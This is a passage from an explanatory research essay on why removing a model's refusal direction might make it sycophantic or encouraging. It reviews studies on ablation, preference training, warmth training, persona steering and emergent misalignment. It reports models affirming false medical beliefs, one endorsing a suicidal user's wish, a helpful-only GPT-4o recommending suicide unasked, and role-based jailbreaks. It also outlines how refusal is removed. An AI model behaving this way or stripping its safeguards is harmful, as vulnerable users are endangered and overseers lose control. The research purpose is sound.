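### Why a side effect doesn't establish an overlap

The stock experiment and the truthfulness studies show that ablation can change answers to questions that call for no refusal, so the edit can affect more than refusal. The first explanation also requires that these changes occur because refusal and caution share part of their representation, but the changes could have other causes.

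The edit may disturb the model in general. An ablated model can no longer use one direction at any layer, so its later computations use altered activations. This could change close decisions, such as a coin-toss prediction or a choice between two answers to which the model assigns similar probabilities, even if caution plays no part. Comparison with a randomly edited copy would help test this, but neither the stock experiment nor the truthfulness studies report one.

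TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, which suggests another possibility. A model may have learned to treat such questions warily during safety training, just as it learned to refuse. Removing that wariness would lower its TruthfulQA score without affecting its doubts about savings plans or business ideas. Arditi and colleagues note that an earlier group saw TruthfulQA scores fall after removing a model's safeguards through further training. That method doesn't delete a chosen direction, so the drop may have more to do with losing safety training than with the geometry of refusal.

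To establish an overlap, researchers would have to measure the two unknowns in the formula: the cosine between the refusal direction and a direction for caution, doubt or sycophancy, and the refusal reading on the prompts where behaviour changed. The forum study suggests measuring the angle between the refusal and truth directions next, much as Fafuła does for optimism. If models with a larger overlap changed more, and in the direction that the sign of the cosine predicts, that would support the first explanation.

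### A test with random edits

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) comes closer to testing this explanation, although it measured moral judgement, not caution. It compared the accuracy of models from three families before and after ablation. Llama's accuracy fell from 75% to 60.4%, or seven more wrong answers on a 48-item test. Ablating random directions of matching size instead left accuracy at about 74.7%, and ablating a direction for the model's persona did not lower it either.

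Llama's judgement also began to decline before its refusals did. With the ablation at half strength, the model still refused 90% of the time, but its accuracy had already dropped by about eight points. The loss of refusal therefore probably did not cause the bad judgement. Llama's refusal direction seems to carry moral information that the model also uses for other purposes, as the first explanation requires.

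The other two families showed no clear loss of moral judgement. Accuracy rose slightly in OLMo, an openly developed model, and fell slightly in Qwen, but both changes were within the range that random edits produced. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, refusal in Llama draws on broad moral content, whereas in OLMo and Qwen it responds more narrowly to harm. If that is right, whether ablation weakens a model's judgement depends on how its family learned to refuse. The falsehoods in the forum study would then need a different explanation, since Qwen had the largest increase there but no clear loss of judgement here. However, the two studies may have used different versions of Qwen, and a test of 48 items could miss a modest effect.

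### Evidence that points the other way

Some results suggest that refusal and truthfulness are linked in the opposite direction from the one this explanation predicts. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) steered a Llama model with 8 billion parameters towards truthful answers. At the strongest setting, its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but the share of harmful requests it answered, on one standard set, also rose, from 0.8% to 74.8%. They traced the effect to components of the model that contributed both to refusals and to false statements.

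In this model, then, more refusal went with less truthfulness. By the arithmetic above, removing refusal should make the model more truthful, but Arditi and colleagues found that ablation lowered the TruthfulQA score of a Llama of the same size and generation by 3.4 points. The two findings may concern different things, because Mahmoud and colleagues define truthfulness partly as not withholding harmless information. Their steering may therefore have made the model readier to answer questions of every kind. Either way, an overlap between refusal and truthfulness doesn't guarantee that removing refusal will make a model less truthful.

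*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that refusal and a model's sense of truth are largely separate. The paper compared models before and after chat training and found that the direction distinguishing true statements from false ones stayed much the same, while the refusal direction changed considerably. If the two were closely linked, chat training should have changed both. The forum study likewise found that the probe could still distinguish true statements from false ones after ablation. These findings are weaker evidence about caution, because a model can represent the facts accurately and still vary in how readily it gives a warning.

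The word "doubt" is ambiguous here, because a model can doubt the user's plan or its own answer. The two kinds of doubt have nearly opposite effects on how it treats people. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that when a user objected to an answer, models abandoned it more often if they had been unsure of it. For example, one Mistral model abandoned its answer on 19.8% of economics questions overall, but on 13.5% of those where it had been fully certain.

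A model that loses doubt about its own answers should therefore be harder to persuade. If the user with the $40,000 insisted that the coin could not lose value, such a model would be more likely to keep disagreeing. The first explanation works only if ablation mainly removes doubt about the user's plan. The evidence of lost doubt so far, from the drop in uncertainty words and the example of the composer who never existed, is mostly about the model's doubt in its own answers.

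## Second explanation: refusal was holding back a model trained to please

A model could encourage people simply because it had learned to please them, without having lost any caution. On this view, training on human approval makes a chat model eager to please on every subject. Refusal hides this on dangerous subjects, because a model that declines to help plan a robbery doesn't go on to compliment the plan. Removing refusal only exposes the existing eagerness, so the model responds to a robbery plan as enthusiastically as it already did to plans for a birthday party.

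This explanation adds a cause to the sceptic's case, so it also predicts that nothing will change in the conversation about the $40,000.

The second explanation also has to show where the eagerness came from and why it would extend to dangerous subjects. It might not, because safety training rewarded refusals on those subjects, so the model may never have learned to answer cheerfully there.

### How preference training can reward agreement

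Developers usually build a chat model in stages. They first train a base model on a huge collection of text, then train it to imitate example answers to instructions. In the next stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this process could magnify a small bias among the raters. Suppose the model sometimes encourages the user with the savings and sometimes warns them, and raters compare the two kinds of answer. A separate reward model learns to give each answer a score, *R*, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer the raters will prefer:

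P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)))

If raters choose the encouraging answer 60 times out of 100, its score must be about 0.41 higher. The developers then train the chat model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In an idealized version of this step, the training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*βR*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger *β* favours high-scoring answers more strongly.

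With a gap of 0.41, each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of an encouraging answer by 1.5. If the model began by encouraging the user 30% of the time, it would do so 39% of the time at *β* = 1, 59% at *β* = 3 and 77% at *β* = 5. By then it would be choosing encouragement more often than the raters did. (The example assumes that all encouraging answers get the same score and all warnings get another.)

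By the same arithmetic, preference training cannot amplify a kind of answer that the model never gives, and it makes encouragement rarer if raters prefer warnings. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the corrections scored at least as high on the rest.

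They then had a model write several candidate replies and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. So whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic depends on what the raters reward.

### What raters reward

Early work found evidence that sycophancy comes from both pretraining and preference training. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. A year later, Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers to correct ones. Many later papers adopted preference training as the standard explanation without testing whether sycophancy came from earlier stages of training.

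The human preference for agreeable answers is fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper by researchers at Meta, graded answers from three collections of human comparisons. In one, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%. The gap was smaller in the second collection and almost vanished in the third. It was often largest where the user was right, which is when a model should agree.

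The exceptions are more relevant to why a model might encourage users. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, people voting on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries, raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. How strongly a model is trained to please could therefore depend on who rated its answers and what the developer asked them to judge.

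Personal advice is even closer to the savings example. *ELEPHANT* (2025), another version of Cheng and colleagues' study of advice, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Raters seem to have rewarded a kind manner but not agreement with the user's plan.

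Developers can also introduce the bias by having a language model, rather than human raters, grade the answers. The Meta researchers had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, and these rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small Llama model trained on 20 such sets of instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The difference is small, especially since the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. Values chosen at random could raise or lower the rate.

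### When sycophancy appears in training

If preference training were the main cause, sycophancy should jump at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. One of their three tests scored advice for emotional validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's framing, so it comes closest to measuring encouragement.

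| Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all of the increase came from the example answers. Across the three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data that most strongly activated a sycophancy direction in each model. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model consisted of example answers and tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun".

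This doesn't fully rule out human approval as a cause. Stronger models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had been through preference training themselves. If raters favored flattery, the smaller models could have learned it from those answers.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, got a different result with one of the same models, OLMo 3. During preference training, the rate at which it abandoned a correct answer when the user objected rose from 12% to 32%. However, much of this training used pairs of answers in which a large Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a small one the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way to an objection. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred,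 the trained model gave way only 0.6% of the time.

The preferred answers did not visibly agree with users more often than the rejected ones, so OLMo 3 seems to have learned sycophancy from small differences spread across the whole dataset. Preference training caused its sycophancy, but not because human raters favored answers that agreed with them.

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from five families, including the base models. Every base model shifted towards an answer that the user suggested along with the question, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a base model had already answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," it mostly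 kept its answer. Every later version changed its answer more often than its base model. In the Tülu family, this tendency was strongest after training on example answers, and preference training reduced it.

In the savings example, then, a model's tendency to go along with a plan the user announces at the start may come from training on ordinary text, while its tendency to drop a warning when the user protests comes from chat training. Nobody has traced open praise for a plan through the training stages in the same way.

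The claim that human approval made these models eager to please is therefore only partly right. But the second explanation only requires that the models were eager to please before anyone removed refusal, whatever the cause, and that is well supported. Pulipaka and colleagues found that eight models from 2026, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still erred towards pleasing people. They were often sycophantic but rarely cold, and seven of them failed to validate the user in at most 5.5% of the scenarios where validation was deserved.

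### Training models to be warm

An experiment at Oxford gives the best evidence that making a model friendlier can also make it more likely to agree with users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained GPT-4o and four models with published weights on the rewritten replies.

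The researchers asked each original model and its warm copy questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. In some versions, the user added a mistaken belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." In others, the user mentioned a feeling, their relationship with the model or how much depended on the answer.

Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. In absolute terms, their error rate was 11 percentage points higher when the user stated a false belief and 7.4 points higher on plain questions with no stated belief, so agreeing with users was not the only problem.

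When the user said they were sad, the gap in errors between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points, although a model trained to seek approval might be expected to yield more to an admirer. The pattern looks more like comforting someone who is sad than seeking approval.

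To test whether retraining in general caused the errors, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Retraining alone evidently did not cause the warm models' extra errors, though cold answers may differ from warm ones in more than warmth.

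In an example from a summary of the study by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), someone asked a warm model whether coughing could stop a heart attack. Its reply called coughing "an interesting response" and expressed amazement that it sometimes gave relief. Most models call the idea a hoax. The warm reply has the bright tone that Hunter described in models without refusal, and it endorses a dangerous idea.

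Yet when Ibrahim and colleagues gave the warm and original models a standard set of harmful requests, both refused at similar rates. This means that a model can become more sycophantic, as the warm models had, without losing refusal. The researchers had helped to preserve refusal by including refusals among the rewritten replies, so warmth training without those examples might have had a different effect.

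The result fits the second explanation in one respect. The model's manner and its willingness to answer harmful requests did not change together, as expected if refusal only determines which requests get an answer. But refusal didn't stop the warm models from affirming false beliefs about medicine or history, because models don't refuse such questions. If refusal restrains eagerness at all, it does so only on subjects where the model would refuse.

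Refusing to help doesn't always stop a model from praising the user. The Gemini model in *The Granularity Gap* flattered the taxpayer while declining to support the claim.

### Positive emotion and people-pleasing

"Trained to please" suggests that the model has learned to seek approval. The warmth study can't show whether it has, because warm writing mixes affection, cheerfulness and deference. A 2026 steering experiment on Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B was meant to separate these three traits.

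The experimenters generated 600 short stories for each of 21 emotions and attitudes, along with neutral stories on the same topics. To find a direction for each emotion or attitude, they averaged each model's activations over the corresponding stories and removed variation that also appeared in the neutral stories. They then averaged the happy, loving and proud directions into a positive-emotion direction, and the approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing directions into a people-pleasing direction.

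They then steered the models along these directions while giving them 100 prompts, which included delusions, pseudoscience and bad business ideas. Another language model judged whether each reply validated a false or questionable premise, and separately whether its tone was warm, neutral or harsh. Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's replies and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic.

Adding the positive-emotion direction made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Adding the people-pleasing direction also raised sycophancy, to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. But the two directions had a cosine of about 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma, so steering towards people-pleasing also steered towards positive emotion. This overlap weakens the evidence that models flatter people to win approval.

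If positive emotion points due east on the two-number map used earlier, people-pleasing points north-east. A step of length 1 in the people-pleasing direction moves an activation about 0.74 east and 0.67 north. To find out which part mattered, the experimenters subtracted the eastward part and steered due north, along the part of people-pleasing that isn't shared with positive emotion. They also did the reverse, removing people-pleasing from positive emotion.

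| Direction added | Effect on sycophancy in both models |
|---|---|
| Positive emotion | Rose |
| People-pleasing | Rose |
| Positive emotion, with people-pleasing removed | Rose |
| People-pleasing, with positive emotion removed | Fell |

Steering with only the part of the people-pleasing direction specific to approval-seeking lowered sycophancy, while the replies stayed warm. It should have raised sycophancy if models validated bad ideas to win approval. The sycophantic effect of people-pleasing therefore seems to have come from what it shares with happiness, love and pride. In Qwen, though, the rate fell only to about 18%, barely below the 20% without steering. For that model, it is safer to conclude that people-pleasing without positive emotion adds no sycophancy than that it reduces it.

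The subtraction may also have changed what the direction represents, because wanting approval partly involves expecting it to feel good. Without that expectation, the direction might represent something more like obedience or careful politeness. The directions also came from stories about emotions, and steering shows only what happens when someone adds them, so an ordinary sycophantic reply might have a different cause. The judge gave the same label to accepting a questionable premise and to praising it, so the experiment doesn't isolate encouragement.

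Even with these reservations, the result is evidence against approval-seeking as the driver of sycophancy, though approval could still be part of how the sycophancy arose. Raters who liked kind answers could have trained a model to write cheerfully, and cheerful writing may bring agreement with it because the two so often go together in human conversation. To explain their warm models, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may trade honesty for warmth in their own conversations and that raters may reward warmth over correctness. *ELEPHANT* found that preferred advice was more validating but no more accepting of the user's framing, which is also consistent with this account. The second explanation would then claim only that the model was trained to sound pleased, which is weaker than claiming that it wants to please.

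### The prediction that nobody has tested

If removing refusal adds nothing new, the edited model should be no more enthusiastic about harmful topics than the original is about harmless ones. For example, if the original praises 30% of ordinary plans, the edited model should praise at most about 30% of harmful plans. A rate of 60% would mean that the edit had added something, or that the model already tended to praise harmful plans more often and refusal had hidden this. A rate of 10% would still be consistent with the explanation, since other parts of safety training might still reduce praise for violence.

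This test could detect a change that appears only on dangerous subjects, which comparing the two versions on harmless requests alone could miss. But the plans would have to match in everything except harm, because people are probably more excited when they describe a wedding than a burglary, and models tend to reflect the user's tone. A fair comparison might pair a plan to slip into a building for a surprise party with a plan to slip in and steal, written in the same style and with the same amount of detail.

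No published study appears to have made this comparison. The closest evidence is Fafuła's stock experiment, in which the ablated models showed extra optimism. That result conflicts with the claim that removing refusal adds nothing new, but the experiment did not test the prediction, because its task included no harmful topics and no user to encourage. The method of removal could also matter. Some helpful-only models seem less warm than ordinary ones, and uncovering an existing tendency to please would not explain that.

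Researchers could test this explanation more sharply by removing refusal from a warm Oxford model and its cold counterpart, then comparing how they respond to harmful plans. If refusal was only hiding a manner the model already had, only the warm model should respond enthusiastically to the burglary, and the gap between the two should be roughly the same as on harmless plans. If both responded enthusiastically, the enthusiasm would have to come from removing refusal.

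## Third explanation: the model takes on a different character

Removing refusal might create new enthusiasm by changing the character the model writes as. In novels and films, someone who helps plan a robbery without hesitating is usually an accomplice, and accomplices tend to think the robbery is a good idea. These stories seldom include a speaker who helps but stays neutral. A model trained on human text might therefore sound enthusiastic when it writes as a willing helper.

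Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, set out this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They hold that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. Chat training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would reply that way to the request, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains.

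### What a compliant answer implies

We can write the inference as a rule of probability:

P(character | reply) = P(reply | character) × P(character) / P(reply)

Suppose a model could be playing a careful adviser, a neutral tool or an accomplice, and it is trained on an answer to a request for help with a robbery. Using invented numbers, say the adviser would answer such a request plainly 1% of the time and enthusiastically 0.1% of the time. For the tool, the figures are 90% and 1%, and for the accomplice, 40% and 50%.

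| Character | Probability before | After a plain answer | After an enthusiastic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful adviser | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Neutral tool | 8% | 81% | 7% |
| Accomplice | 2% | 9% | 85% |

Plain compliance mostly points to the tool, and an enthusiastic example is needed to point to the accomplice. But this depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the accomplice had started at 8% and the tool at 2%, the same plain answer would have made the accomplice the most likely character, at 54%.

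The third explanation therefore holds only if neutral helpers are rare among the characters a model has learned, at least for dangerous requests. They may not be, since Marks and colleagues note that features associated with chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, which is close to a neutral tool, are often active when a model talks to users.

Another reason to expect a modest effect is that the model is doing what the user asked. Models trained to slip insecure code into their answers unasked can become malicious on unrelated subjects, but training on the same code has little of this effect when the user requests it. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. By the same logic, a model that explains a robbery when asked should change less in character than one trained to sabotage people.

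### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for characters in models' activations, since characters might exist only in how readers interpret a model's text. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to each play 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, oracle and ghost. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to collect 1,200 replies. Another model labelled how fully each reply played its role, and the researchers discarded replies that did not play it. They then averaged the activations for each role, and for 1,200 replies in the model's ordinary manner.

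The line along which the roles differed most was nearly the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts lay towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The ordinary assistant lay almost at the extreme of the professional end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference between two averages:

*a* = (average activation as the ordinary assistant) − (average activation across the roles)

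The further an activation lies along *a*, the closer the model is to its default character.

Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to take on another identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

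Steering towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful role, which normally succeeded 65–89% of the time. Refusals rose only slightly. More often, the model engaged with the question but turned it in a harmless direction, for example by suggesting a boycott to a user who wanted to disrupt a business. So the assistant character seems to include some restraint separate from refusal, and a model that left this character could lose that restraint too.

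The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character, but not which character it has taken on, which could be bubbly, sinister or just strange. In one test, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in the first exchange and asked a harmful question in the second. Models further from the assistant end tended to give more harmful answers, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from that end, and only the demon was especially harmful.

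### Which conversations cause drift

Models also moved along the axis when nobody had assigned them a role. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The models stayed near their default character in the coding and writing conversations, but the therapy-like and philosophical ones moved them well away from it, whichever model played the user.

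The model tended to drift from its usual character when users pressed it to reflect on its own workings, demanded that it describe its experiences, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed emotional vulnerability. It kept that character when they asked technical questions, requested editing, or made practical how-to requests.

In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B talked to a simulated user who was in distress and growing attached to it. At first the model responded cautiously and described itself as an assistant. Later it claimed a special bond with the user, while its activations gradually shifted away from the pattern associated with the assistant character. When the user spoke of wanting to leave the world behind, the model endorsed the idea instead of treating it as an emergency.

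This model was the ordinary published version, with its refusals intact, and the user had not used a jailbreak. The user was confiding in the model rather than asking for anything it had learned to turn down, so it did not refuse.

Lu and colleagues then replayed the user's messages while limiting the drift. Their method, activation capping, sets a lowest permitted reading, *τ*, along the axis (with *a* scaled to length 1):

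*h′* = *h* − min(*a·h* − *τ*, 0) *a*

If the reading *a·h* is above *τ*, nothing changes. If *τ* is 2 and the reading is −1, the formula adds 3, which raises the reading to 2. With capping, Llama still engaged with the user but suggested contacting other people, and it treated the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress.

Qwen drifted in a similar way with a user who believed they were uncovering a theory of AI consciousness. It hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned that their family was worried, it was calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it went back to hedging and did not reinforce the belief.

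Each case is a single conversation with a simulated user, but the replay used the same user messages, so the drift probably contributed to the encouragement. On a larger scale, capping also cut harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a role by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability. This is good evidence that a change of character can make a model encourage people, but it does not show that removing refusal causes such a change, because these models drifted with their refusals intact.

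### Personas that bad training brings out

Better evidence that training can change a model's character comes from emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A copy of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

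Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. This program breaks each activation down into a few features from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction, which researchers can add to the model's activations or subtract from them to change its behaviour. One of the roughly 2.1 million features controlled the misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to normal GPT-4o made the model reply like a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their bad behaviour. The researchers had built the set of features from the text GPT-4o learned from before chat training, which suggests that the bad advice brought out a type of character the model had already learned.

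The intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before answering sometimes included a name for the character. After OpenAI rewarded a version of o3-mini for writing insecure code, a "bad boy" persona appeared in the model's reasoning.

A toxic villain or a "bad boy" would not obviously flatter users, but several of the other strong features concerned sarcasm, and one was most active on satire that urges people into reckless schemes. A cheerful endorsement of a bomb plan could come from a satirical character like that, which would make it closer to parody than to people-pleasing. Checking whether this feature is active when an altered model responds enthusiastically would help test this explanation.

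### A helpful-only GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues also tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used for internal evaluations. Its developers had filtered refusals out of its training examples and then rewarded it for answering every request. On 44 prompts meant to bring out malicious or unethical replies, it scored 7% for misalignment before any further training.

About half of the bad replies recommended suicide to users who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their lives. Most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions. Further training on some harmless human-written datasets, or on examples of cheating at programming tasks, raised the score to up to three times its original level, but the bad replies still mostly fell into the same few kinds.

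Losing refusal does not by itself explain these replies, because the users had not asked for anything harmful. The third explanation also fits poorly, because an accomplice or a flatterer takes the user's side, and these replies urged harm on people who had not proposed any. OpenAI had trained the model to write cruel insults and instructions for self-harm when users asked for them, so it may have started producing them unasked. A new character should also affect many kinds of answers, but the helpful-only model became broadly misaligned only after the researchers trained it on bad advice or insecure code.

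OpenAI's follow-up post from December 2025, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, described features that weakened after training on bad advice. The one that weakened most seemed to represent the assistant character. Restoring it brought every misaligned model's misalignment score below 1%. But suppressing protective features like this one in normal GPT-4o mostly did little to misalign it. Losing some of the default character apparently doesn't make a model malicious unless another character takes its place.

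One of the ten most protective features was most active on supportive advice from peers, with personal stories, tips and encouragement. "Supportive" and "generous" were also among the traits that Lu and colleagues found closest to Llama's default character. The default assistant already has an encouraging side, so a "bubbly persona" might be the same character responding to a new subject, as the second explanation holds.

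Emergent misalignment is also less common than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 models with published weights. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a direction in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that helps cause it. When they added this direction to a model that shared only its early training with the Qwen model, 2.8% of replies became misaligned. Whether training used the direction at all depended on the training method. So even training on deliberately bad examples does not reliably give a model a new character, and training on answers that merely comply with harmful requests should do so even less reliably.

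### When refusal disappears on more than one topic

Training a model to stop refusing requests on one topic can also reduce its refusals on others. Mushtaq and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing requests on a single topic, either cybersecurity or safety, then measured refusals in seven areas, including privacy, bias and medical or legal advice. Refusals also fell in areas the training had not covered, and this effect spread further with the safety training than with the cybersecurity training. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, used a different training method and also found that compliance learned in one category of harm spread broadly to others.

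A change of character could explain why removing refusal in one area can also remove it in others. Someone who will help with hacking is more likely to help with harassment, so examples of the first make the second more probable. But Mushtaq and colleagues computed a direction for each concept and found that refusal was more likely to disappear in areas whose concepts resembled the target concept in the models' early layers. Overlap between topics could therefore spread the change without a new character, just as overlap between refusal and caution does in the first explanation.

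Researchers could separate the two accounts by testing topics that are far apart in the model's activations but that the same sort of person would help with, such as forging a prescription and rigging a vote. A change of character should affect the model's behavior on both. The experiment would have to score tone as well as refusals.

### Why would an edit change the character?

Unlike retraining, ablation gives the model no examples from which to infer a character. It deletes one direction, so it could change the character immediately only if that direction helped represent the character.

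Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, measured the cosine between the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis in a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 7–8 billion parameters. It was −0.118 in Llama and −0.060 in Qwen, so the two directions are almost at right angles. By the ablation formula given earlier, deleting a refusal reading of 5 would move the Llama activation about 0.6 (5 × 0.118) along the axis, towards the assistant end because the cosine is negative. Later layers could change this, but the geometry gives no reason to expect an ablated model to abandon its default character.

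Zhong and Li also found a persona vector for compliance, which is a direction that separates a model's activations when it displays that trait from its activations when it doesn't. The vector's cosine with the refusal direction was −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen, a modest overlap but well beyond what they found for random directions. Deleting the same refusal reading would therefore move the activation towards the compliant character by 0.9 in Llama and 1.4 in Qwen. The compliant character in this experiment gives information without caveats, so it is more like a neutral tool than a flatterer.

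Steering Llama towards the compliant character reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 2%, although more than half of its replies became incoherent. Removing the persona component brought refusals back to about 97%, while removing a random component had no effect. So character controlled whether the model expressed a refusal. The third explanation requires the reverse, that refusal influences character, and these experiments do not show that.

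Refusal may also be too recent an addition to carry much of the character. Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant Axis already had meaning in models without chat training, where steering along it brought out helpful human types such as therapists and consultants. By contrast, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that OLMo's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the closest equivalent before chat training. Deleting a late addition like this could leave an older character largely intact. (Arditi and colleagues found a clearer forerunner of refusal in other models, so this may vary by family.)

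Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. Kabir and Tiganj gave altered models personality questionnaires and found the largest changes after training on harmful answers. Changes after ablation were milder and varied by model family. The experimenter who let two copies of Gemma 4 talk to each other also thought the ablated version had kept much the same persona.

### The model's own words as evidence

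An edit could still change the character indirectly. A model predicts each word from all the words before it, including its own. When an ablated model starts to explain how to commit a robbery, the rest of its reply builds on an opening that a careful adviser would not have written. Marks and colleagues describe this process in jailbreaks that force a reply to open compliantly, where the model continues as if the Assistant had agreed. Ablation could have the same effect, without any training examples, in every conversation where the original model would have refused.

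This version of the explanation predicts enthusiasm only after the model has agreed to something the original would have refused. It does not predict any change in the conversation about the $40,000, where both models would help from the start. It also does not explain why the ablated models in the stock experiment were more optimistic, since the originals had refused nothing there. Fafuła cautions, however, that each model played only one role in one language, so the shift may be specific to that role.

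A character picked up this way may not last. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mainly on the user's latest message. In one conversation, a jailbreak had Qwen play a broker of inside information. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back to the assistant end, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. Most tests of altered models consist of requests for instructions, and practical how-to requests are among the messages that keep a model near its default character. Some helpful-only models also express regret about a harmful answer when a user asks about it, which would be unusual for an accomplice.

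Researchers could test the indirect route by giving an original model and its ablated copy the same conversation history, in which the assistant has already answered a harmful request in neutral language. The user would then ask about putting $40,000 into one cryptocurrency. If earlier compliance is enough to make a model take on the character of an accomplice, both versions should encourage the user more than they do after a harmless history. If only the ablated copy becomes more encouraging, the edit must have changed how the model responds to that history. Measurements along the Assistant Axis would show whether either version had left its default character.

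## Do refusal and sycophancy use the same internal machinery?

According to the first explanation, whatever ablation removes to stop refusals was also limiting the model's sycophancy. The evidence so far comes from the behaviour of ablated models that became more optimistic about share prices or more likely to invent facts. Researchers have also traced refusal and sycophancy through the layers of several models, which allows a more direct check. But they have nearly always studied the two behaviours separately, so we have to combine results from studies that weren't designed to be compared.

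### What would count as sharing

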